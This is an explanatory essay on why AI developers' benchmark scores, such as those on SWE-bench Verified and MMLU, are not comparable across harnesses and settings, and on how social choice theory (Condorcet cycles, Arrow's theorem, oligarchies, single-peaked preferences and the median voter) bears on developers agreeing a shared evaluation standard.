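# How AI developers agree on shared evaluation standards

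## What an evaluation standard is and why developers' results do not match

An evaluation standard is a shared rule about what to test in an AI model, how to run the test, or what must follow from a result. It would have to be shared mainly by developers, the companies and laboratories that train the models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish test scores when they release a new model, and buyers, journalists and officials compare them. The scores are often not comparable because each company ran the test in its own way. Agreeing on one way is partly a technical problem, but it is also a problem of collective choice, since developers want different tests to count, and of incentives, since some standards burden the company that adopts them.

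### Basic terms

An evaluation is any procedure that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule, used to compare models. The example here is SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark of 500 tasks that OpenAI (2024) released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark independently, explains in *SWE-bench Verified* that each task comes from an issue, typically a bug report or change request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model must write a code change that resolves the issue, and automated tests check whether the change works. The score is the share of tasks solved.

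A language model on its own produces only text. To open a file or run a program, it needs a harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run it on a benchmark. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), this software assembles the text that the model receives at each step, carries out the model's commands, checks the output, and determines when to retry and when to stop. Many authors call the software part of the harness a scaffold. Every score depends on both the model and the harness, but most published tables list only the model.

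A threshold is a result, fixed in advance, at which something must happen. A score of 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified is not a threshold on its own, but it would become one if a developer required extra security before releasing any model that scored above it. OpenAI came close to such a rule in 2024, when it counted the ability to complete software engineering tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

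Developers can therefore agree on three things: what to measure, how to run the test, and what they must do in response to a result. They can agree on one without agreeing on the others. Two companies may both report SWE-bench Verified scores but give their models different tools. They may also run the test identically while only one of them treats a high score as a reason to delay a release. A shared testing method may require a developer to spend some computing time and give up a flattering score, whereas a shared duty to hold back a model could cost it months of sales.

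### Written standards and de facto standards

In most industries a standard is a document. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) takes its definition of a documentary standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Under that definition, a standard is an "agreed-upon way to carry out a technical process" that subject experts develop and a recognised professional organisation typically approves and publishes. What counts as consensus varies. The International Organization for Standardization has strict voting procedures and rules for balancing participants' interests, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical rules for the internet, works by "rough consensus". Around the 1980s, small groups of private firms also began to write standards together, which was faster but excluded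 most other interests.

A de facto standard has no such document behind it and becomes standard because enough people use it that others have a reason to use it too. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, wrote that academia and industry had long considered SWE-bench Verified "the commonly accepted standard". No standards body had voted on it, and its standing suffered just as informally when OpenAI announced, in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, that it had stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. Abdu and Jacobs warn against treating such tests as if they had the authority of written standards. The difference matters when comparing scores because a written standard can specify the procedure, while developers using SWE-bench Verified shared the benchmark's name but decided nearly everything else themselves.

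### One benchmark, run several ways

Anthropic changed its procedure for SWE-bench Verified in nearly every release from Claude 3.7 Sonnet onwards. It tested that model on 489 of the 500 tasks and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, dropped the planning tool and switched off reasoning, the mode in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers. That setup seems to have lasted until Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic reported the average of 5 runs. For Opus 4.6 it switched reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Mythos and Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 runs and set the reasoning effort to the maximum.

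OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini until it stopped using the benchmark, whenever it described its method, it used a subset of 477 tasks and averaged 4 runs. Google published few details for Gemini 2.5. For Gemini 3 it averaged 10 runs, apparently on the full set, and gave the model a command line, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer. Epoch AI uses a different subset, the 484 tasks it could validate on its own infrastructure, and substantially upgraded its scaffold in February 2026.

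The number of runs probably matters least. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs averaged, but averaging more runs does not systematically raise or lower the score, and the error of a benchmark-wide average can already be small. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can arrange scattered information into a hierarchy, three identical runs of one model over 150 tasks gave averages within 0.4 points of each other.

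The choice of tasks can matter more. Suppose a model solves 80 per cent of OpenAI's 477 tasks. Its score on the full 500 could be anywhere from 76.3 per cent, if it failed all 23 missing tasks, to 80.9 per cent, if it solved them all. Zhang and colleagues note that papers report gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances, so the missing tasks alone could hide a gain of that size. Tools and reasoning change what the model can do during the test, and nobody can work out their effect from the published score.

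Strictly speaking, the scores that OpenAI reported from o3-mini onwards are not comparable with Anthropic's, because the two companies used different sets of tasks. Comparisons between successive Claude models also fail. A reader comparing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effect of switching reasoning on. In the table of SWE-bench Verified results in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the document that describes the model's tests, only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 share a setup. Using a different subset of tasks or a different number of runs might eliminate a three-point gap between two models, but it would not eliminate a very wide one.

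The same thing happened on other benchmarks. On AIME, a mathematics competition, OpenAI scored o1 by majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem and o3 by majority vote over 8. By GPT-5, it seems to have dropped the voting and let the model use tools, and it warned readers not to compare results with tools directly to results without them.

Some of these changes have ordinary causes. A fault in the computing infrastructure can spoil a few runs shortly before a launch, and a team under pressure may average the runs it has. There is also a good argument for using different tools, because developers train their models to work with particular tools and an identical harness may suit one company's model better than another's.

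### How far apart two scores can be

IBM Research's article *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* says that results from nominally identical evaluations can vary by up to 20 percentage points, but it gives no source for the number. The article also describes one case without the figures. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the article, cites the two scores for that case. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark, MMLU, a gap of 14.9 points.

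Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had investigated this case in 2023 in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects with four options per question, which would seem to leave little room for interpretation. Three programs nevertheless scored it in three ways. The original code, by the benchmark's makers at Berkeley, looked only at the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest. HELM, from Stanford, let the model choose its next word from its whole vocabulary, so that a model which produced something other than the right letter got no point. The harness of EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, compared the probabilities of complete answers, letter and text together. The prompts differed slightly too. Hugging Face ran the same models through all three programs, with these results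 in per cent:

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The choice of evaluation code changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. LLaMA 65B beats Falcon 40B by 7.8 points with the original code and by 6.6 with HELM, but loses by 3.9 with the EleutherAI harness. Contributors to that harness later rewrote its MMLU code to match the original's scores. The documented gap in IBM's example is 15 points, and only IBM's statement supports the figure of 20.

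The harness can affect scores more for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools, and the gaps can exceed 20 points. Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified with one scaffold and 34 per cent with another. On the full SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reported Epoch AI's tests along with a smaller gap on a science exam, where one model scored between 74 and 80 per cent depending on configuration. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* adds that results also differ with how the model is accessed, such as which company's servers run it.

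Zhang and colleagues argue from evidence like this that, among models of similar ability on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder counterpart to SWE-bench Verified, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other when they used the same harness, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher with Anthropic's own harness than with the shared one.

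Later measurements make it unsafe to assume that the harness matters more than the model. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covers 8 models and 4 harnesses over many benchmarks, and finds that the spread between models is 5.2 times the spread between harnesses. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), one model did 400 spreadsheet tasks in three harnesses. For each pair of harnesses, the results ruled out a difference above 2 points with 90 per cent confidence. In *InfoOrgBench*, changing the harness moved the scores of seven of nine models by at most 2.3 points, and the largest shift was 5.3 points. These results conflict with earlier ones partly because of the choice of models. A sample that includes weak models will show a wide spread between models, and Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to closely matched models. Current harnesses may also be more alike than the older scaffolds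 were. A shift of 2 to 5 points is still enough to reorder models with nearly equal scores.

Readers could allow for such shifts if they knew the settings, but they usually do not. Batzner and colleagues collected more than 200,000 results and found that 98 per cent of the records did not identify the platform that ran the model. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026), a survey of evaluation software, found that only 22.8 per cent of harnesses could estimate a margin of error. Zhang and colleagues would accept either a single harness for all models or a design that deliberately varies the harness and reports the effect. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a more modest remedy, which is to publish the settings and flag any two scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5 per cent of the scale.

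### Who has a say

Developers run many of the most widely reported tests, and they do so for several reasons. In *Separating signal from noise*, OpenAI wrote that it reports results with each release to track progress, and that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and affect research priorities. Good scores also help sell models, so a developer has some interest in tests on which its model does well and in staying free to decide how to run them.

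Academic groups made many of the benchmarks, including MMLU, and want others to use their work. Batzner and colleagues offer these groups visibility in return for using a common format. Harness makers want uniformity. EleutherAI explains in *Evaluating LLMs* that it built its harness so that every model would be tested with the same inputs and code.

Independent evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or check its safety practices, need scores they can compare across companies. Some also have political aims. Abdu and Jacobs quote the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes benchmarks, describing them as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". Governments have both interests too. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations at the centre of its work. In its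 AI Action Plan the following month, the White House sought influence over international standards so that they promote innovation and "reflect American values". The UK's AI Security Institute publishes its own harness, Inspect.

These groups do not have equal weight. Latent Space described the withdrawal from SWE-bench Verified as a move that "only OpenAI could have made".

### Two problems of aggregation

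Suppose the developers met to choose a standard coding evaluation. Each would rank the candidates. One company might prefer SWE-bench Pro to SWE-bench Verified and like a new private test least, while another might have the reverse order. The list of all their rankings is called a preference profile. An aggregation rule, such as majority voting, turns the profile into one collective ranking or choice. The developers have their own interests, and they can bargain, misstate their preferences, or ignore the outcome.

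If the standard they choose contains several tests, someone has to combine the results into one verdict on each model. Much of the same mathematics applies, with tests in place of voters and models in place of candidates. In the MMLU table above, for example, two of the three programs rank LLaMA 65B above Falcon 40B, so LLaMA wins by majority. Unlike voters, tests have no wishes and cannot bargain. Their scores also show by how much one model beats another, as well as the order, although a point on one test may not be worth the same as a point on another.

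| | Choosing a standard | Ranking models |
|---|---|---|
| Who "votes" | Developers | The tests in the standard |
| On what | Candidate standards | AI models |
| Content of each "vote" | An order of preference | Scores, or the order they imply |
| Outcome | One standard for all developers | One ranking of models, or a verdict on each |

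## Arrow's theorem and a vote among developers

Suppose three developers want to settle on one coding evaluation and have three candidate standards. Under standard X, every developer runs a public benchmark with the same harness. Under Y, each developer runs that benchmark with its own harness, roughly as happens now. Under Z, an independent evaluator runs a private test and chooses tools to suit each model.

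Developer 1 wants a shared harness and does not want to give an outsider early access to its models, so its ranking is X, Y, Z. Developer 2 has spent heavily on its own tools and would rather accept the private test than the shared harness, so its ranking is Y, Z, X. Developer 3 suspects that its rivals have trained on the public tasks. It wants the private test or, failing that, the shared harness, so its ranking is Z, X, Y.

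### Majority voting and the order of votes

The obvious procedure is to vote on two standards at a time. X beats Y by two votes to one, because Developers 1 and 3 prefer it. Y beats Z by two to one, because Developers 1 and 2 prefer it. But Z beats X by two to one, because Developers 2 and 3 prefer it. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each developer's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern, now called a Condorcet cycle, in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) introduces the subject with the same three rankings. Adding voters would not necessarily remove the cycle. Three blocs of 100 developers with these rankings would produce the same result, with majorities of 200 to 100.

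If the group simply holds two votes, and the winner of the first goes into the second, it will get a result. The result depends on which pair comes first:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Standard adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | X | X against Z | Z |
| Y against Z | Y | Y against X | X |
| Z against X | Z | Z against Y | Y |

If everyone votes for the option they prefer, the standard left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order can decide the outcome. Political scientists call this power agenda control. If Developer 1 chaired the meeting, it could put Y against Z first and get X. Someone reading the minutes would see a clear majority for X, but not that two of the three members preferred Z to X. A neutral custom can also decide the outcome. Many assemblies vote on the rival proposals first and then put the winner against the existing rule. Here that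 would keep Y, the current practice, although two of the three developers prefer X.

Most votes do not run into this problem. Leaving out ties, each developer can rank three standards in 6 ways, so three developers have 216 combinations of rankings. Only 12 of them produce a cycle. In the other 204, one standard beats both of the others and wins whatever the order of the votes. If all rankings were equally likely, a cycle would occur in about 6 per cent of cases, but there is no reason to think that companies' rankings are equally likely.

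### Counting points

Voting with points avoids cycles, because point totals can always be ordered. The best-known method is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, notes that Formula One and the Eurovision Song Contest use methods of this type. In the example above, every standard would get 3 points, so the result would be a tie instead of a cycle.

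Under a points system, removing a losing candidate can change the winner. Suppose three developers rank the standards X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins. Then the evaluator withdraws Z, its private test. Nobody has changed their mind about X and Y, but X now wins by 3 points to 2. A developer that wants Y to win therefore has a reason to nominate Z, even if it expects Z to lose, and doing so is also a form of agenda control.

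Withdrawing an option is the simplest way to see the problem, but the same thing can happen with the list unchanged. Suppose that the two developers who prefer Y rank the standards Y, X, Z. X now gets 8 points and Y gets 7. All five developers order X and Y exactly as before, and the collective order of X and Y has reversed because two of them moved Z. (They would also have an obvious reason to lie about Z.)

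Different rules can disagree completely about the same ballots. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known rules produce three different winners:

| Rule | Method | Collective ranking |
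|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Add up 2, 1 and 0 points | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | Eliminate the option with the fewest first places, then count again | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | Where majorities form a cycle, ignore the narrowest one | B, C, A |

Developers would therefore have to agree on a voting rule before they could vote on a standard. A company that could guess the others' rankings would know which rule to argue for to get the standard it prefers. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, describes the choice of method as itself a value judgment.

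### The theorem

Condorcet, Borda and their successors examined voting procedures one at a time. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, took the opposite approach. He listed properties that any acceptable procedure should have and asked which procedures had all of them. He published the answer in 1951. If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, at least two, then no aggregation rule satisfies all of these conditions:

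1. Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible preference profile.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties. Any two options are comparable, and if X is at least as good as Y and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Weak Pareto: if every voter strictly prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if every voter orders X and Y the same way in two profiles, the collective order of X and Y is the same in both.
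5. Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows for every pair of options in every profile.

Universal domain suits a body that writes its voting rule before it knows what its members will want. Holliday and Kelley (2021), in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem*, remark that no democratic institution could be expected to discard all the votes whenever the ballots fail some mathematical test. Nor could a consortium of developers. Social ordering rules out cycles and gives the developers a fallback if their first choice of standard becomes unusable. Under weak Pareto, if every developer prefers a shared harness to separate ones, the group must prefer it too. Under independence, the group's choice between X and Y cannot depend on where anyone ranks Z, which it did in the points vote.

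A dictator in Arrow's sense gets its way in every possible profile, including those in which all the others want the opposite. Latent Space wrote that only OpenAI could have made the move away from SWE-bench Verified, but getting its way once does not make a company a dictator. A dictator also does not need to have any influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-member committee on which one member always adopts a neighbour's opinions. He is always in the majority and so counts as a dictator, although he influences nothing. The example works only because universal domain does not hold, since he never disagrees with both of the other members.

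None of the five conditions is superfluous. With three or more developers, each of the following rules fails one condition and satisfies the other four (assuming, for the last rule, an odd number of developers who report no ties):

| Rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | Social ordering |
| Borda count | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Copy one developer's ranking | Non-dictatorship |
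| Always return the same fixed ranking | Weak Pareto |
| Majority vote, but discard any set of ballots that produces a cycle | Universal domain |

The theorem needs at least three options because majority voting works well with two. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, with two options and an odd number of voters, majority voting is the only rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike, always picks one winner and never penalises an option for gaining support. A group of developers could cut its list to two standards before the vote, but then the main dispute would be over which two to shortlist.

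### How the proof works

A standard proof shows that any rule that satisfies the first four conditions has a dictator. It uses decisive groups. A group of developers is decisive for X over Y if the collective ranking puts X above Y whenever all its members prefer X and everyone else prefers Y.

A group that is decisive over one pair of standards is decisive over every pair. Suppose a group is decisive for X over Y, its members rank the standards X, Y, Z, and everyone else puts Y first and orders X and Z however they like. The collective ranking puts X above Y because the group is decisive, and Y above Z because every developer prefers Y to Z, so it must put X above Z. By independence, the position of Y doesn't affect the collective order of X and Z, so the group can secure X over Z however the others rank those two. *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory* (2014) uses nearly the same profile for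 this step. If the members instead rank the standards Z, X, Y and everyone else puts X last, the same reasoning gives the group Z over Y. Repeating these two moves covers every pair.

The other half of the proof shows that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller one. Divide the group into two parts, P and Q. Let the developers in P rank the standards X, Y, Z, those in Q rank them Y, Z, X, and all remaining developers rank them Z, X, Y. These are the three rankings that produced the Condorcet cycle. Everyone in P and Q prefers Y to Z, so the collective ranking has Y above Z. There are now two possibilities:

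- X is level with Y or above it. Then X is also above Z. Only the developers in P prefer X to Z, so P has prevailed against everyone else. By independence it would do so in any profile with the same preferences over X and Z, which makes P decisive for that pair and therefore for all pairs.
- Y is above X. Only the developers in Q prefer Y to X, so Q is decisive by the same argument.

Weak Pareto makes the group of all developers decisive. When a decisive group is divided, one part is still decisive and can be divided again. Since the number of developers is finite, this process ends with a single developer who is decisive over every pair, which makes that developer a dictator. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls the two steps field expansion and group contraction.

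The argument also works in reverse. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) shows that any rule satisfying every condition except social ordering must produce a cycle for some profile. Majority voting is the most familiar case of this general problem.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all his conditions for every profile, but this does not show that agreement is impossible in any given case. If every developer ranks X first, for example, any rule that satisfies weak Pareto puts X on top. Developers might also never have the rankings for which their rule fails. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about combining several measures of a model into one ranking.

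### Whether the conditions fit developers

Developers who need a common test may not need a full ranking of tests, but according to Conitzer and colleagues, a similar theorem holds for rules that name only a winner or a set of acceptable options. Grossi explains that choosing and ranking are also closely connected, since the top of a ranking is a choice, and a group can produce a ranking by repeatedly choosing a winner and removing it from the list. The lower places can matter in practice too. When OpenAI advised other developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified, anyone who took the advice needed a second choice.

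Universal domain is a reasonable requirement for a consortium that will vote for years on tests nobody has designed yet, but much less so for a single meeting of five companies that already know each other's positions. Those companies need a rule that works for only one profile, so independence, which compares the results of two profiles, does not apply. In 1976, Robert Parks and, separately, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published versions of the theorem for a single profile. These versions replace independence with a neutrality condition, under which any two pairs of options with the same pattern of support must get the same collective order. Developers could sensibly reject that condition. They might let a bare majority change a test's time limit but want broader support for a duty to delay a model. Majority voting may also produce no cycles if the companies' rankings have enough structure,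 for example because everyone mainly cares about cost.

Independence is probably the most doubtful of the five conditions. An example from Holliday and Kelley shows why. In the original cycle, Developers 1 and 3 prefer X to Y and Developer 2 prefers Y to X. If the developers keep those preferences but all put Z last, X has a majority over Y and no standard has a majority over X, so X should come first. In the cycle, X has the same majority over Y, but Y has an equal majority over Z, and Z has one over X, so a rule that treats all developers and all standards alike has to rank the three equally. Independence nevertheless requires the rule to rank X and Y the same way in both cases. Holliday and Kelley conclude that the lead X needs over Y should depend on the rest of the developers' rankings.

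Calling the other options "irrelevant" also assumes that they should not affect the comparison. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objected that the word conflates options that nobody can choose with options that are on offer but outside the pair being compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the 2000 US presidential election. Independence excludes voters' opinions of Ralph Nader from any comparison of George W. Bush and Al Gore, although Nader was on the ballot. It likewise excludes the fact that a developer ranks Z between Y and X, which may be some evidence that the developer strongly prefers Y to X. The best argument for keeping independence is that developers have an incentive to fake such evidence if the voting rule uses it.

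Giving up weak Pareto would achieve very little. Holliday and Kelley cite a result by Yasusuke Murakami and Robert Wilson, who required only that, for any two options, the group ranks the first above the second in at least one profile. The rule must then have either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

A more basic objection is that developers rarely vote. SWE-bench Verified became a standard without a vote, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's permission to drop it. When companies do negotiate, one might accept a rival's benchmark in return for a say over the harness, or they might draft a fourth standard that combines parts of X and Z. Arrow's framework has a fixed list of options and uses only the order in which each voter ranks them, so a company that finds X a minor nuisance counts the same as one that expects X to cost it months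 of sales. The framework also doesn't account for a company that loses the vote and ignores the result. The theorem applies most directly to an organisation with members, a charter and a voting rule, and only loosely to the informal way most AI benchmarks have become standard.

Bargaining does not remove the cycle. Suppose that any two of the three developers can impose a standard on the third. If the group adopts X, Developers 2 and 3 would both gain by switching to Z. Developer 1 could then offer Developer 2 a switch to Y, which both prefer to Z, but then Developers 1 and 3 would both want to return to X. The group would need some other reason to stop, such as the burden of changing tests every few months or a rule against reopening decisions.

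### Oligarchies and consensus

The remaining option is to relax social ordering. As Arrow stated it, the condition applies to ties as well as to strict preferences. If the group is indifferent between X and Y and between Y and Z, it must also be indifferent between X and Z. That seems a lot to ask of a committee. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1969 that some rules satisfy all the other conditions when only strict preferences must be transitive.

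The philosopher Allan Gibbard explains in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014) that each of these rules has a unique set of members who decide any issue on which they are unanimous. If they are divided, the group as a whole is indifferent. Each of them therefore has a veto, and Gibbard called the arrangement a liberum veto oligarchy. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. Gibbard described the system as "vastly unsatisfactory" in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions* (2014).

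Suppose Developers 1 and 3 are the oligarchs in the original example. Both prefer X to Y, so the group ranks X above Y. They disagree about how Z compares with X and with Y, so the group is indifferent between Z and each of them, even though it ranks X above Y. Neither oligarch can overrule the other, so there is no dictator, but Developer 2's ranking has no effect on the result.

Vetoes still appear if social ordering is relaxed even further, to require only that strict preferences never form a cycle. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Julian Blau and Rajat Deb for such rules when they also satisfy independence, treat all options alike and never penalise an option for gaining support. If the voters are divided into no more groups than there are options, at least one group has a veto. With three developers and three standards, each developer can be a group of its own, so at least one developer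 alone can block the others.

When developers outnumber standards, no single company needs to have a veto. Holliday and Kelley describe a rule that prevents cycles by requiring a large majority. With three options, one ranks above another only if more than two-thirds of the voters who have a preference between them prefer it. The majorities in the original cycle were exactly two-thirds, so none of them would count. Among six developers, five would have to agree, so one objector could not stop the rest. But the threshold rises with the number of options, and with ten standards it would be more than 90 per cent.

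If every developer is an oligarch, the group can prefer one standard to another only when nobody objects. This is close to decision by consensus, and Holliday and Kelley accept that unanimity may be reasonable for small committees that value it and can achieve it. Standards bodies are usually less strict. The Internet Engineering Task Force uses "rough consensus", which does not require everyone to agree, so no single participant has the kind of veto Gibbard described. People who seek consensus also revise proposals until the objections stop, whereas Arrow and Gibbard assumed fixed options.

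Gibbard's result also does not cover what happens after a tie. In the original example, where all three developers are oligarchs, they disagree about every pair of standards, so the group is indifferent among the three standards. But the developers still have to test their models, and if they cannot agree they will carry on with Y, the current practice. Developers 1 and 3 both prefer X to Y, but Developer 2 can keep Y indefinitely by withholding its consent, without persuading anyone that Y is better.

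## When developers' preferences can be combined

Relaxing the social ordering requirement leaves some developers with a veto. Giving up universal domain, the requirement that a rule work for every combination of preferences, can have much smaller drawbacks. The best-known case is a group whose members all place the options on one line, for example from strict to lenient.

### Options on one line

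Suppose five developers must set the highest failure rate a safety test will tolerate, such as the share of dangerous requests a model may answer. They want limits of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. Each developer likes a limit less the further it is above or below the one it wants. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, because a graph of how much a developer likes each limit rises to a single peak and then falls. The graph need not be symmetrical, so a developer that wants 5 per cent may prefer 10 to 2, or 2 to 10.

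The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states the condition for three options at a time. It must be possible to order the options so that, whenever one lies between two others, every voter prefers it to at least one of them. The cycle among standards X, Y and Z fails this test in every order. Developer 1 ranks Z last, Developer 2 ranks X last and Developer 3 ranks Y last, so whichever standard is in the middle, one developer prefers both of the others to it.

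The Scottish economist Duncan Black imagined a committee that puts every motion to a vote against every other, as Vlek explains in *Duncan Black*. In 1948 he proved that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, the median voter's favourite beats every other option. Here the median is 5 per cent. Against 10 per cent, it gets the votes of the developers that want 1, 2 and 5, because 10 is further above each of their favourites than 5 is. Against 2 per cent, it gets the votes of those that want 5, 10 and 20. Every other option loses to 5 in the same way.

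The remaining limits don't form a cycle either. The developers' preferences over any three limits are still single-peaked, so one of the three beats the other two. A longer cycle would contain a cycle of three (leaving out ties), so longer cycles cannot occur. Majority voting therefore satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

The developers could instead take the mean of their five figures, which is 7.6 per cent. But if the last developer reports 50 instead of 20, the mean rises to 13.6, and if it reports 82, the mean is the 20 per cent it wanted. The others cannot prevent this, because even if all four reported 0, it could report 100 and still get 20.

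The median stays at 5 per cent when the last developer reports 50. That developer could change the result only by reporting a figure below 5, which would lower a limit it already finds too strict. The developers that want 1 and 2 per cent could only raise a limit they already find too loose, and the one that wants 5 already has the limit it prefers. The median is therefore strategy-proof, which means no party gains by misreporting its preferences.

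Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, worked out which other rules have this property when each voter reports only a favourite point. He considered rules that treat all voters alike and are efficient, meaning that they never pick an option when everyone would prefer another. Every such rule adds some fixed ballots to the real ones, fewer than there are voters, and takes the median of them all. Five developers could add four:

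| Fixed ballots | Limit adopted | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Two at 0, two at 100 | 5 per cent | The median developer |
| Three at 0, one at 100 | 2 per cent | The second-strictest developer |
| Four at 0 | 1 per cent | The strictest developer |
| Four at 3 | 3 per cent | The fixed ballots, because developers disagree about which way to move |

A group can use fixed ballots to favour caution without giving anyone a reason to lie. In the second row, the limit rises only if four of the five developers want it higher. In the third row, a single developer can keep it from rising, which restores the veto. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects Moulin's description with an equivalent one that lists the groups of voters large enough to move the result.

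All of this depends on the developers having single-peaked preferences, and they may not. A company might most prefer a limit of 1 per cent, which it could advertise, then no limit, and last a limit of 10 per cent, which would cost money without improving its reputation. One such company does not necessarily create a cycle, but cycles are no longer ruled out. A weaker condition, which Amartya Sen published in 1966, is also enough to prevent cycles. Among any three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks last, or one that no voter ranks second.

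Discussion before a vote might help by getting participants to see the options as points along the same line, even if they still disagree about which point is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that experiments with deliberative opinion polls, which record people's preferences before and after a group discussion, are consistent with this idea but do not settle it. Gordienko and colleagues look for single-peaked patterns in benchmark data, with metrics as the voters.

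### A second dimension

A standard rarely has only one part that matters. Suppose it sets a limit on failures and also requires a certain amount of spending on tests for each model. Developer 1 would like a limit of 1 per cent and a cost of $1 million, Developer 2 wants 10 per cent and $1 million, and Developer 3 wants 4 per cent and $10 million. Each prefers whichever package is closest to its favourite, counting one percentage point the same as $1 million. Their preferences are then single-peaked on each dimension taken alone. Four packages are on the table, and the last three columns give their distance from each developer's favourite:

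| Package | Failure limit | Testing cost | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | $4m | 3.2 | 8.5 | 6.3 |
| B | 7% | $1m | 6.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| C | 6% | $7m | 7.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 |
| D | 10% | $9m | 12.0 | 8.0 | 6.1 |

Suppose C is the current rule. B beats C with the votes of Developers 1 and 2. A then beats B with the votes of Developers 1 and 3, and D beats A with the votes of Developers 2 and 3. After three honest votes, the group has adopted D, although all three developers prefer C to D.

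This outcome does not depend on the particular numbers. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when packages differ on several dimensions, one can withstand every majority challenge only if the voters who want to move away from it balance each other almost perfectly. With three developers like these, one developer's favourite would have to lie exactly on the line between the other two favourites. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's result to very large electorates, where the number of voters who want to move in any range of directions must equal the number who want to move in the opposite range.

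When no package is stable, the cycles are usually very large. McKelvey (1979) proved in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* that, under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can lead from almost any package to almost any other. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore reach almost any outcome, including one like D that everybody likes less than an available alternative. According to Fiorina and Shepsle (1980) in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, some political scientists took such results to mean that a science of politics was impossible, while others were less concerned.

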